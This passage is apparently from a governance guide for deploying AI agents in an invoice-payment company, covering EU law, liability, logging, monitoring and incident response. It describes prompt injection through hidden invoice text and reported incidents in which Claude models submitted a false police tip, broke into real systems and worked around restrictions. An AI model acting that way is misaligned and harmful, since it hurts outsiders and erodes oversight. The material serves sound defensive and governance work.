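Screening CVs is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so Article 26 won't normally apply to the invoice assistant.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged CV screener for years without falling under Article 26,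 but replacing the underlying model might end that exemption.

European Union law already requires every deployer, including the invoice company, to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among its staff. Deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Before July 2026, the law required a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff.

A deployer's duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act still apply when an outsider attacks the system. If a hidden instruction corrupts a high-risk system's results, a regulator can still ask whether the people overseeing the system were trained to notice and whether the deployer kept the logs. But the article doesn't entitle an applicant who was rejected because of the corrupted results to compensation.

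### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made it much harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

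SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It disclosed only the broad method, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. No one disputed that the processing was automated. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the CJEU concluded that producing it was itself an automated decision.

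The judges also wanted the customer to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer couldn't get one from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human review takes a decision outside the rule only if it involves real deliberation. A recruiter who accepts every score after a quick look would probably not meet that standard.

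The ruling affects the earlier plan for screening 4,000 CVs, in which 3,350 people were rejected without anyone reading their applications. In the EU, those rejections are probably automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in their 2018 guidelines that an employer may need automatic sifting when it receives tens of thousands of applications, but 4,000 applications make a weaker case for it. At a minimum, the company should tell rejected candidates that they can ask for a person to read their CV. If 5% ask, someone will have to read about 168 CVs, which takes 14 hours. If no exception applies, people have to make the rejections.

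Article 22 applies in the same way whether the model misread a CV by itself or because of hidden text. A week after SCHUFA, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the same court held that an organisation can't avoid paying compensation under the GDPR merely because outsiders carried out the attack. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. But the hack alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate, so good precautions still help an organisation's defence.

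The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed weakening it, but an early draft from the member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position on the wider package and were waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own. Until both agree, the current text applies.

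### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even without proof that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

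The text adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. A consumer whose AI assistant deletes the family photos because of a hostile email may have a claim. PocketOS would have none under these rules for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was professional.

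Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) applies this to a hacker who exploits a vulnerability, and the same reasoning should cover someone who hides an instruction in a document.

The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. They can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, because the problem has been known by that name since 2022.

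A deployer can become a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service also takes on the liability. So does a business that sells an agent under its own brand, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Irish government had published no draft by 4 December. The UK is only consulting on a similar change.

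### Should the user or the maker pay?

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligent uses of AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies in a supply chain. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back.

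Italy has acted alone in making it easier to bring claims for harm caused by AI. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and sue the liability insurer directly.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues that the agent's owner is mainly responsible. His argument is theoretical rather than an interpretation of any statute, and it starts from the principle that nobody can make a promise on behalf of someone else. A provider can only offer a service, and the recipient decides whether to use it. The model returns text, the software around it controls whether the tool call runs, and the owner chose to run that software. This fits the invoice assistant well, since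 a company that pays whenever the model writes a payment call has chosen to accept every such call.

The argument's weakness is that a choice means less when the person making it can't judge the options. The invoice company can add a control layer, but it can't inspect how the provider trained the model. A consumer can do even less, which is a good reason for product liability law to put the burden on the manufacturer. Burgess partly allows for this. He would examine whether an agent's builders promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, and he expects many cases to end in a compromise between several parties.

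### The attacker and the employees

An attacker who uses hidden text to obtain money commits fraud under ordinary criminal law and owes the victim the full amount, but is hard to find before the money disappears. The courts that punished people for hidden text in legal filings could identify them more easily because those people had signed the documents.

Employees rarely have to pay for honest mistakes at work. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for the negligence of staff doing their jobs, and some countries restrict what the employer can then recover from the employee. In Germany, for example, an employee normally owes nothing for slight negligence and only a share of the damages for ordinary negligence. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, an employer that appoints an overseer who lacks training or authority will itself be in breach.

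Criminal liability is possible in serious cases. The Italian decree made it an offence to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but only when the omission endangers life or safety. A clerk who approves a false invoice would not meet that threshold.

### What supplier contracts leave out

Commercial software contracts usually exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, promise little about the accuracy of AI output, and cap the supplier's total liability at about a year's fees. They often make the customer responsible for checking results. Contracts for agents can go further. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA. The Product Liability Directive stops manufacturers from using such terms against injured people, but not against business customers who lose money.

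Suppose the invoice company pays its supplier $2,000 a month and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees. The company could then recover at most $24,000 from the supplier. The finance director has accepted a possible loss of $100,000, so the company or its insurer would bear at least $76,000 of that.

No provider is likely to promise that its model will never obey a hidden instruction. A supplier can reasonably make promises about the ordinary software around the model, and a deployer should ask for these terms:

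- The assistant will pay only accounts in the customer's register and will stay within stated limits. If it breaks either rule, a higher liability cap applies.
- The supplier will report known attacks and weaknesses promptly, and give notice before it changes the model.
- After an incident, the supplier will preserve its logs and hand over the relevant ones within a fixed number of days.
- The supplier will cover claims by outsiders that result from its own breach of the contract, and will carry insurance for this.
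- The customer can suspend the service and leave without penalty after a serious security failure.

A small company may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large provider. In that case, it should set its payment limits assuming it will recover nothing.

Companies that build high-risk AI systems for the EU will have more leverage over their suppliers, because the EU will require a written agreement covering the information, technical access and help these companies need to comply. A company that turns a general AI system into a CV screener becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then disclose the general system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless it clearly prohibited customers from turning it into a high-risk system. Anyone planning such a project should check for that prohibition before signing.

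### A fraudulent payment of $4,000

In the earlier example, a criminal sent an invoice with hidden text and changed bank details from a real supplier's mailbox, and the control layer held the payment. Suppose instead that the company has no rule that checks accounts against the register, so the assistant pays the criminal $4,000 for goods the supplier has delivered.

A company that pays a criminal instead of its supplier normally still owes the supplier, and it makes little difference whether the criminal fooled a clerk or a language model. But the supplier's own carelessness may have let the criminal in. In Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford (2018), a buyer had sent about $736,000 for 20 cars to a hacker who was using the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side had been better placed to prevent the fraud. In a similar dispute, the supplier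 would have to explain its email security, and the company would have to explain why nobody phoned to check the new bank account.

The company's bank probably owes nothing, since the order came from the company's own system with valid credentials. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transfers in the United States, also lets the receiving bank rely on the account number unless it knows the name doesn't match. In the euro area, banks have had to compare the name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch since October 2025. A bank that fails to do this must refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch. A company that releases all its payments at four o'clock should keep the check on, and its software should hold any payment that triggers a warning.

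The company's claim against the model's provider looks weak. The directive doesn't help, because it compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover purely financial loss. Any contract with the provider probably excludes or caps liability for the loss, and the provider can point to public warnings that models may obey hidden text. If the company bought the whole assistant from a vendor that had promised to check accounts against the register, it has a much better claim against that vendor.

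Article 26 doesn't apply, and Article 22 of the GDPR would matter only if the assistant had made a significant decision about an individual, such as refusing to pay a self-employed plumber. So unless the supplier was careless or a vendor broke a promise, the company will most likely pay twice, once to the criminal and once to the supplier. It may have insurance, but some fraud policies cover only losses caused by deceiving an employee. The company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy also covers losses caused by deceiving software.

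### Questions without a ruling

No court appears to have decided a case in which hidden text made an agent move money. These questions remain open:

- Did the company authorise the payment? Its system sent the order, but an outsider chose the payee. Banks will argue that a customer who gives software the power to pay accepts what the software does.
- What precautions count as reasonable care? The published advice from security agencies gives claimants something to point to, and a company that let a model release payments with no outside check would be in a weak position.
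- Is a model defective because it sometimes obeys hidden instructions? A manufacturer can answer that every current model does so, but a court may still decide that people are entitled to expect safeguards around it.
- Does a person really decide if the summary in front of them was false? SCHUFA concerned a score that lenders followed in almost all cases. It left open how much a reviewer must check before the decision counts as human.

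## Monitoring, stopping and investigating the system

The company first has to notice a fraudulent payment and find out what happened, whoever bears the loss. The control layer can't do this alone, because it only checks each call against its rules. The company also needs a record of what the assistant did, and someone has to review it soon enough to act.

### What to record

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For each invoice, the company should keep:

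- the original email and attachments, the sender, and the text that software extracted from them;
- everything the model received and everything it wrote;
- every tool call with its exact values, the control layer's verdict, the rule behind that verdict, and the tool's reply;
- every approval or rejection, with the person's name, the time and what the screen showed;
- the versions of the model, the developer's instructions and the rules in use at that moment.

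Every log entry for an invoice should carry the same case number, so that an investigator can follow the invoice from the mailbox to the bank. Recording versions matters because many failures begin with a change. If payments start going wrong on 12 May and someone edited the instructions on 11 May, the investigator can check that edit first.

Logging only the system's actions is a common shortcut that hides attacks. The entry "paid supplier 4471 $3,200" looks the same whether or not the invoice contained a hidden instruction, so the company needs the invoice itself to find out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and permissions.

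### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can destroy evidence without anyone breaking into the system. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. It does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. A document could contain a hidden instruction to do the same thing.

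The agencies therefore want agents to have no write access to logs. At the invoice company, the control layer and the tools should write the entries and send them to a separate store that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The control layer should write each entry before it runs the call and hold the call if the write fails. Otherwise, an attacker who fills the disk could make payments that leave no record.

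Even a protected log can be incomplete, because a tool may do things that the monitoring software doesn't record. The agencies suggest checking independent records against each other. The invoice company's bank statement is one such record. Software can match every outgoing payment to a log entry each morning, and a payment without an entry probably means that something bypassed the control layer.

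### Learning what normal looks like

Before the company allows the assistant to release payments, it can have the assistant only prepare them for a month or two, and record how it usually behaves. Useful measures include the share of invoices that fail a check, the number of tool calls per invoice and the number of payments per supplier. If more invoices arrive at the end of the month, the company needs separate figures for that period.

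Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing recent behaviour with such a baseline using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the usual share of outcome i, and pᵢ is its recent share. Suppose the company normally pays 94% of invoices automatically, sends 4% for approval and finds a problem with 2%. One week, the shares are 90%, 4% and 6%. Then

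D = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.94) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.04) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.02) ≈ 0.027

If nothing had changed, D would be close to zero. With about 2,300 invoices a week, chance alone would rarely push it above 0.002, so something has changed. The cause may just be that a large supplier has redesigned its invoices.

This measure is good at detecting broad changes, such as the effects of a new model version, but bad at detecting a small number of attacks. For example, if ten hostile invoices a month fail a check, the share of failures rises only from 2% to 2.1%, and D is about 0.00003.

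Detecting small attacks requires rules about sequences of actions. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which looks normal alone but suspicious if it is the fifth in a row to the same destination. The invoice company's limit of $5,000 per payment would let all five through. They also recommend that automatic adjustments only tighten the limits, so that an attacker can't train the system to be more lenient. Their proposal is theoretical, and they haven't measured how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

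### What refused calls reveal

An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls. Suppose an invoice on Monday leads the assistant to request a payment to an unregistered account, and the control layer refuses. On Wednesday, another invoice from the same sender leads it to request $5,400 for a registered account, but that amount is over the limit. On Friday, the requested amount is $4,900. By Wednesday, before the company has lost any money, the two refusals suggest that someone is testing its rules.

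In the safer design, where the model that reads invoices has no tools, the equivalent is a form that fails its checks. For example, an account field that contains a sentence instead of a number is worth investigating.

Most failed calls have innocent causes. If a software update renames a field, hundreds of calls involving many suppliers may fail within an hour. Failures from an attack are more likely to involve a few senders and similar wording. A lack of failures doesn't prove the system is safe, because an attacker may have practised elsewhere.

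### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company also buys a detector for hostile invoices. It catches nine of the ten that arrive each month, but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 invoices.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are real, which is about 8%. The detector is fairly accurate, but harmless invoices outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If *r* is the share of invoices that are hostile, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless invoices that it flags, then

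share of alerts that are real = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If one invoice in 100,000 is hostile, the company still gets about 100 alerts a month, but only about one a year is real.

Catching all ten hostile invoices would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 8% to 47%. A buyer should therefore ask for a detector's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate, and measure both on the company's own invoices.

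### Sorting the alerts

At five minutes each, 109 alerts take about nine hours a month, or five alerts per working day. The company can afford that. The danger is that a clerk who has just dismissed eleven false alarms will dismiss the twelfth alert as well. Software can help by combining each flag with the other records and acting on the urgent cases before anyone looks:

| What the software finds | What it does immediately | When a person looks |
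|---|---|---|
| A flag on an invoice that already needs approval | Shows the flag to the approver | With the invoice |
| A flag on a payment waiting for the four o'clock release | Holds the payment | Before four |
| A flag on a payment that has already gone out | Holds other payments to that supplier | Within an hour |
| Several flags or refused calls linked to one sender | Holds everything from that sender | Within an hour |
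| A payment on the bank statement with no log entry | Withdraws the assistant's payment tool | Immediately |

The reviewer compares the visible page with the extracted text and checks what the assistant tried to do. Many false alarms, such as those caused by watermarks, take less than a minute to review. If an alert is real, the reviewer should search for the same wording in other invoices. Recording each verdict lets the company calculate what share of its alerts are real instead of assuming 8%.

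One hostile invoice a month still gets past the detector. Random samples would rarely include it, so planting test invoices is a better way to estimate what the detector misses.

Larger organisations may need a model to do some of the sorting. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of model runs) for signs that Claude had reached the internet, a cheap first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The invoice company could have a model summarise the evidence for each alert. That model would also be reading hostile text, so it should have no tools and should not be able to close alerts.

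### A false police tip

Logs don't help if nobody looks for the right thing in them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect.

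Claude was doing the task Anthropic had given it, not responding to a prompt injection. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The case is still useful evidence about slow detection, because a company faces the same delay whatever caused the action.

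Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam, and the police found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A monitor that looks only for broken rules would probably have missed the tip, because no rule mentioned forms. Flagging any action that affected an outsider and couldn't be undone would have been more useful. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A monitor could have raised an alert based on the repetition alone.

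Anthropic describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. Many started with an unclear or impossible task. The invoice company could therefore watch for runs where the assistant keeps retrying, for example because an order number doesn't exist.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also introduced measures that detect and block these actions, and in testing they stopped every reported case. That is a good sign, but it is weak evidence that the measures would stop cases nobody has found yet.

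The invoice company's finance director accepted a loss of up to $100,000, based on a limit of $50,000 a day and someone noticing a fraud within two days. If noticing took 72 days and payments went out every day, the loss could reach $3.6 million. The company should measure how long it takes to notice planted test payments and use that time to set the daily limit.

### Stopping the assistant

Some stops have to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The invoice company would stop five times a day if every flag shut down everything, so most responses in the table above hold only one payment or one sender.

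Suppose a new supplier phones on Tuesday morning to ask why it hasn't been paid. The log contains two payments to it on Monday, of $3,800 and $4,100, but the supplier doesn't recognise the account. The company should do the following:

1. Withdraw the assistant's access. The owner on duty cancels its credentials for the payment software and the mailbox. Telling the model to stop is not enough, because it may not obey and because a thief may have copied the credentials. If the assistant has started other agents, they lose their access too.
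2. Halt pending actions. Payments in the queue for four o'clock will still go out with the model switched off, and so will any automatic retries.
3. Reverse what can be reversed. Someone calls the bank immediately, while a recall may still be possible. Wrong matches can wait.
4. Preserve the evidence. While one person talks to the bank, another copies the logs, emails, settings and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions to storage that nobody can edit.
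5. Trace the cause, and find every other payment it affected.
6. Notify the people affected. These include the supplier, the insurer, the police and whoever supplied the software. If personal data leaked, an EU company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

The steps overlap, and notification shouldn't wait until the investigation is finished. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it discovered the tip. A short first message with the known facts would let a supplier check its own mailbox the same day.

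The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can return to one known to work. Operators must copy the evidence first, because restoring an old version may overwrite the text or setting that caused the problem. Restoring the software doesn't recover lost money, and the old version may have the same weakness. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, a hidden instruction may remain in them, so the company should also restore the notes from a copy made before the first hostile document arrived.

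Meanwhile, suppliers still need to be paid. Checking all 10,000 invoices by hand would take hundreds of hours, but staff can start with those due that week. After a fix and a retest, the assistant can return to preparing payments for people to release. It can regain access to its payment tool once that has gone well for a while.

### Finding the cause

In this example, the log records a rule change that investigators could easily miss if they blamed the hidden text in the fraudulent invoices and stopped there. The previous Friday, a developer had changed the rules so that the software used the account number on the invoice whenever the supplier register had none. The new supplier's entry was blank and the criminal's account number was openly printed on the invoice, so the company would have paid the criminal even without the hidden text.

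The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding causes in the whole system instead of a single broken part. Here, the investigators would ask about three problems that deleting the hidden text from the mailbox would not fix: why one developer could change a payment rule alone, why nobody retested the assistant afterwards, and why purchasing could register a supplier without an account.

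They also need to search widely for other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, but the search missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. A complete search is easy for the invoice company, which should compare every payment since Friday with the register, not just look for invoices with similar hidden text.

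The assistant's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning when it wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 about possible harm at various points in its run, it acknowledged some in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note. Investigators should also check an agent's confession against the tool calls, because the confession is only text generated by a model.

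### The limits of replaying a model

People investigating a failure in ordinary software often reproduce it to find the cause. This works less well with a language model, because the software running it usually picks each token partly at random, so one replay proves very little. If a hidden instruction works 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it will fail in all ten of ten replays. It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

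The investigators can learn more from a comparison, running the invoice 200 times as it arrived and 200 times without the hidden text, with the payment tool connected to a dummy ledger. If the assistant asks to pay the criminal equally often in both sets, the hidden text probably made no difference. Anthropic used a similar method on its incidents, restarting Claude from a saved point after changing something in the text. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers added a reminder to stay within the task immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when they put the reminder three steps earlier. A replay that starts from a slightly different point can therefore give a very different answer.

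Repeated runs can also show that a good outcome was lucky. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic warns that a replay can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. The websites and tools may have changed since, and a simulated reply may affect what the model does next. A provider may also withdraw the model version. The company should therefore save enough records at the time to show what happened, and use replays only to test explanations of why it happened.

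### Log size and privacy

The agencies warn that agents' logs can become very large and repetitive. Much of the repetition occurs because the software sends the model the whole text so far at every step. If each of ten steps adds 3,000 tokens, the full text is 30,000 tokens long, but saving the complete input at every step stores 165,000. For *n* equal steps, the log is (*n* + 1)/2 times as long as the full text. Storing each piece once, with a list of the pieces the model received at each step, avoids the repetition without losing anything.

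Storage is a minor problem for the invoice company. It processes 10,000 invoices a month at 30,000 tokens per invoice, which comes to about 1.2 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token, plus the original files. Storage is a bigger problem for agents that run for many hours. The security exercises that went wrong at Anthropic lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

A complete log creates a privacy risk because it contains suppliers' bank details and, in the hiring system, thousands of people's CVs. It may also contain passwords and access tokens that the agent used, which would make it a good target for a thief. Software should remove passwords and tokens before it writes an entry. The company should encrypt the rest, let only a few people open it, and record each time they do. Most staff who watch for unusual patterns need only the counts and verdicts, not the documents.

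Deleting old logs protects people's data, but it can also destroy evidence before anyone knows it is needed. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a company that deleted all its logs after 90 days would have had none from January left to examine. Unless the law requires otherwise, the invoice company could keep the full text for a year and the tool calls, verdicts and version numbers for longer. A shorter period is easier to justify for CVs, since most applicants have no further dealings with the company. Whatever the period, someone must be able to suspend deletion as soon as an investigation starts.

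## Assembling the governance framework and checking that it works

The invoice company now has spending limits, approvers, owners, logs and a way to stop the assistant. These controls depend on one another. For example, the finance director accepted a possible loss of $100,000 because the daily payment limit is $50,000 and staff were expected to notice and stop a fraud within two days. If a test shows that they now need three days, either the limit has to fall to about $33,000 or the director has to accept a possible loss of $150,000. People may miss this if the treasury manager keeps the limit, the accounts department keeps the test results and the director sees neither.

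Two rules combine the separate controls into one framework. First, when controls give different verdicts on a payment, the strictest applies, so the detector can hold a payment that is within the spending limits but can't release one that exceeds them. Second, a single record lists every control with its owner, proof that it works and a condition for suspending the system.

### What the published frameworks supply

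A company doesn't have to invent all of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the broadest account of the risks, in five classes:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration: the system is insecure from the start. In the agencies' example, a support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling component can keep using old approvals to reach customers' accounts.
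- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: errors spread between connected agents. For example, agents hand each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results.
- Accountability: nobody can tell what caused an action.

On prompt injection, the agencies write that "agents inherit LLM vulnerabilities" and that input controls, such as filters, "can partially mitigate many common risks". They don't predict whether anyone will solve the problem. They recommend more than 100 practices, from phased deployment to cryptographic proof that an agent's code is unmodified, and leave organisations to prioritise them.

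The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more practical about that choice. It includes case studies from companies that grade their agents by risk. But the companies describe their own systems and rarely report how often those systems fail.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. It is useful for dealing with suppliers because it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). However, it mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, and none of its provisions mentions agents.

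OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks specific to agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The document links most of them to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, an example of goal hijacking. Other risks include poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and explanations that mislead people into approving harm. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its separate list for language model applications, based on both expert rankings and thousands of incidents. Excessive agency, meaning a system can do more than it should, is now third on that list. The project has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce controls while an agent is running.

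The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general method but no finished controls for agents. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to the online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, version 1.0 was still current in April 2026, with a revision pending. NIST is planning overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. It renamed that project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but the only overlay document available to download is an outline for predictive AI.

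ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI in general, including policies, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior management. Outside auditors can certify compliance, but a certified company's assistant could still follow instructions in a malicious document and send money to criminals.

All of these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

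| Framework | Status | Best use for the invoice company | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Published in May 2026 | Finding risks | An order of priority |
| IMDA | Version 1.5, updated in June 2026 | Staged autonomy and change reviews | Measured failure rates |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | Supplier checks and disposal | Provisions specific to agents |
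| OWASP's list for agents | Published in December 2025 | Looking for attacks the company has missed | A process for approving a system |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, revision pending | Organising the work | Specific controls for agents |
| NIST overlays | In development | None yet | Any published agent overlay |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Regular audits | Technical limits on tool calls |

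### Do existing security rules fit agents?

The six agencies want organisations to manage agents "within established cyber security frameworks" because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. But they acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

Both statements can be true, because a company's rules work for different reasons. Spending limits, backups and separate networks work the same way whether a clerk or a model is acting. Other rules depend on facts about people. A clerk can be fired for breaking policy, can make only so many payments in an hour, and usually has a login nobody else uses. IMDA points out that authentication systems are typically designed for a single individual, so they work poorly when an agent acts for several users with different permissions or starts other agents.

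The company can test each existing rule by asking whether it would restrain an employee who works extremely fast, doesn't fear dismissal and might obey a stranger's email. An annual security course wouldn't, but a payment tool that rejects unregistered accounts would. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that existing policies should state how they apply to agents.

The agencies' advice is therefore a good starting point. A separate AI department with its own rules for incidents, purchasing and access would duplicate work and create new gaps. But the company has to replace the rules that depend on human behaviour, because rewording them to mention agents is not enough.

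### The release gate

A release gate is a point that a system can't pass until a named person has seen specific evidence. For the invoice assistant, that evidence could be:

1. The completed record, with proof less than 90 days old for every control.
2. A test in which software sends forbidden tool calls straight to the control layer, as though an attacker already controlled the model.
3. The results of the hidden-instruction tests, compared with limits that the system owner set beforehand.
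4. A timed shutdown and a successful return to the previous version.
5. The finance director's written acceptance of the remaining risk.

Missing evidence counts as a failure. The system owner presents the evidence, but the finance director decides, with advice from someone outside the project.

The evidence should come from attempts to break a control, not from a description of it. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested data access controls on an internal assistant at the property company City Developments Limited. The testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about business areas those accounts couldn't see. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The invoice company could similarly test whether one supplier's invoice can be used to extract another supplier's prices.

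### Raising autonomy in stages

Passing the gate shouldn't give the assistant its full powers at once. The agencies' advice to start small and expand in phases might work like this:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process copies of old invoices and pay nothing | Its matches agree with past decisions, or staff can explain the differences |
| 2 | Prepare payments for 1,500 real invoices a month, which people release | 3,000 payments in a row without a serious error |
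| 3 | Pay up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day | Two months without a wrong payment, and new attack tests |
| 4 | Pay up to $5,000 at a time and $50,000 a day | Stays here only while every control in the record passes |

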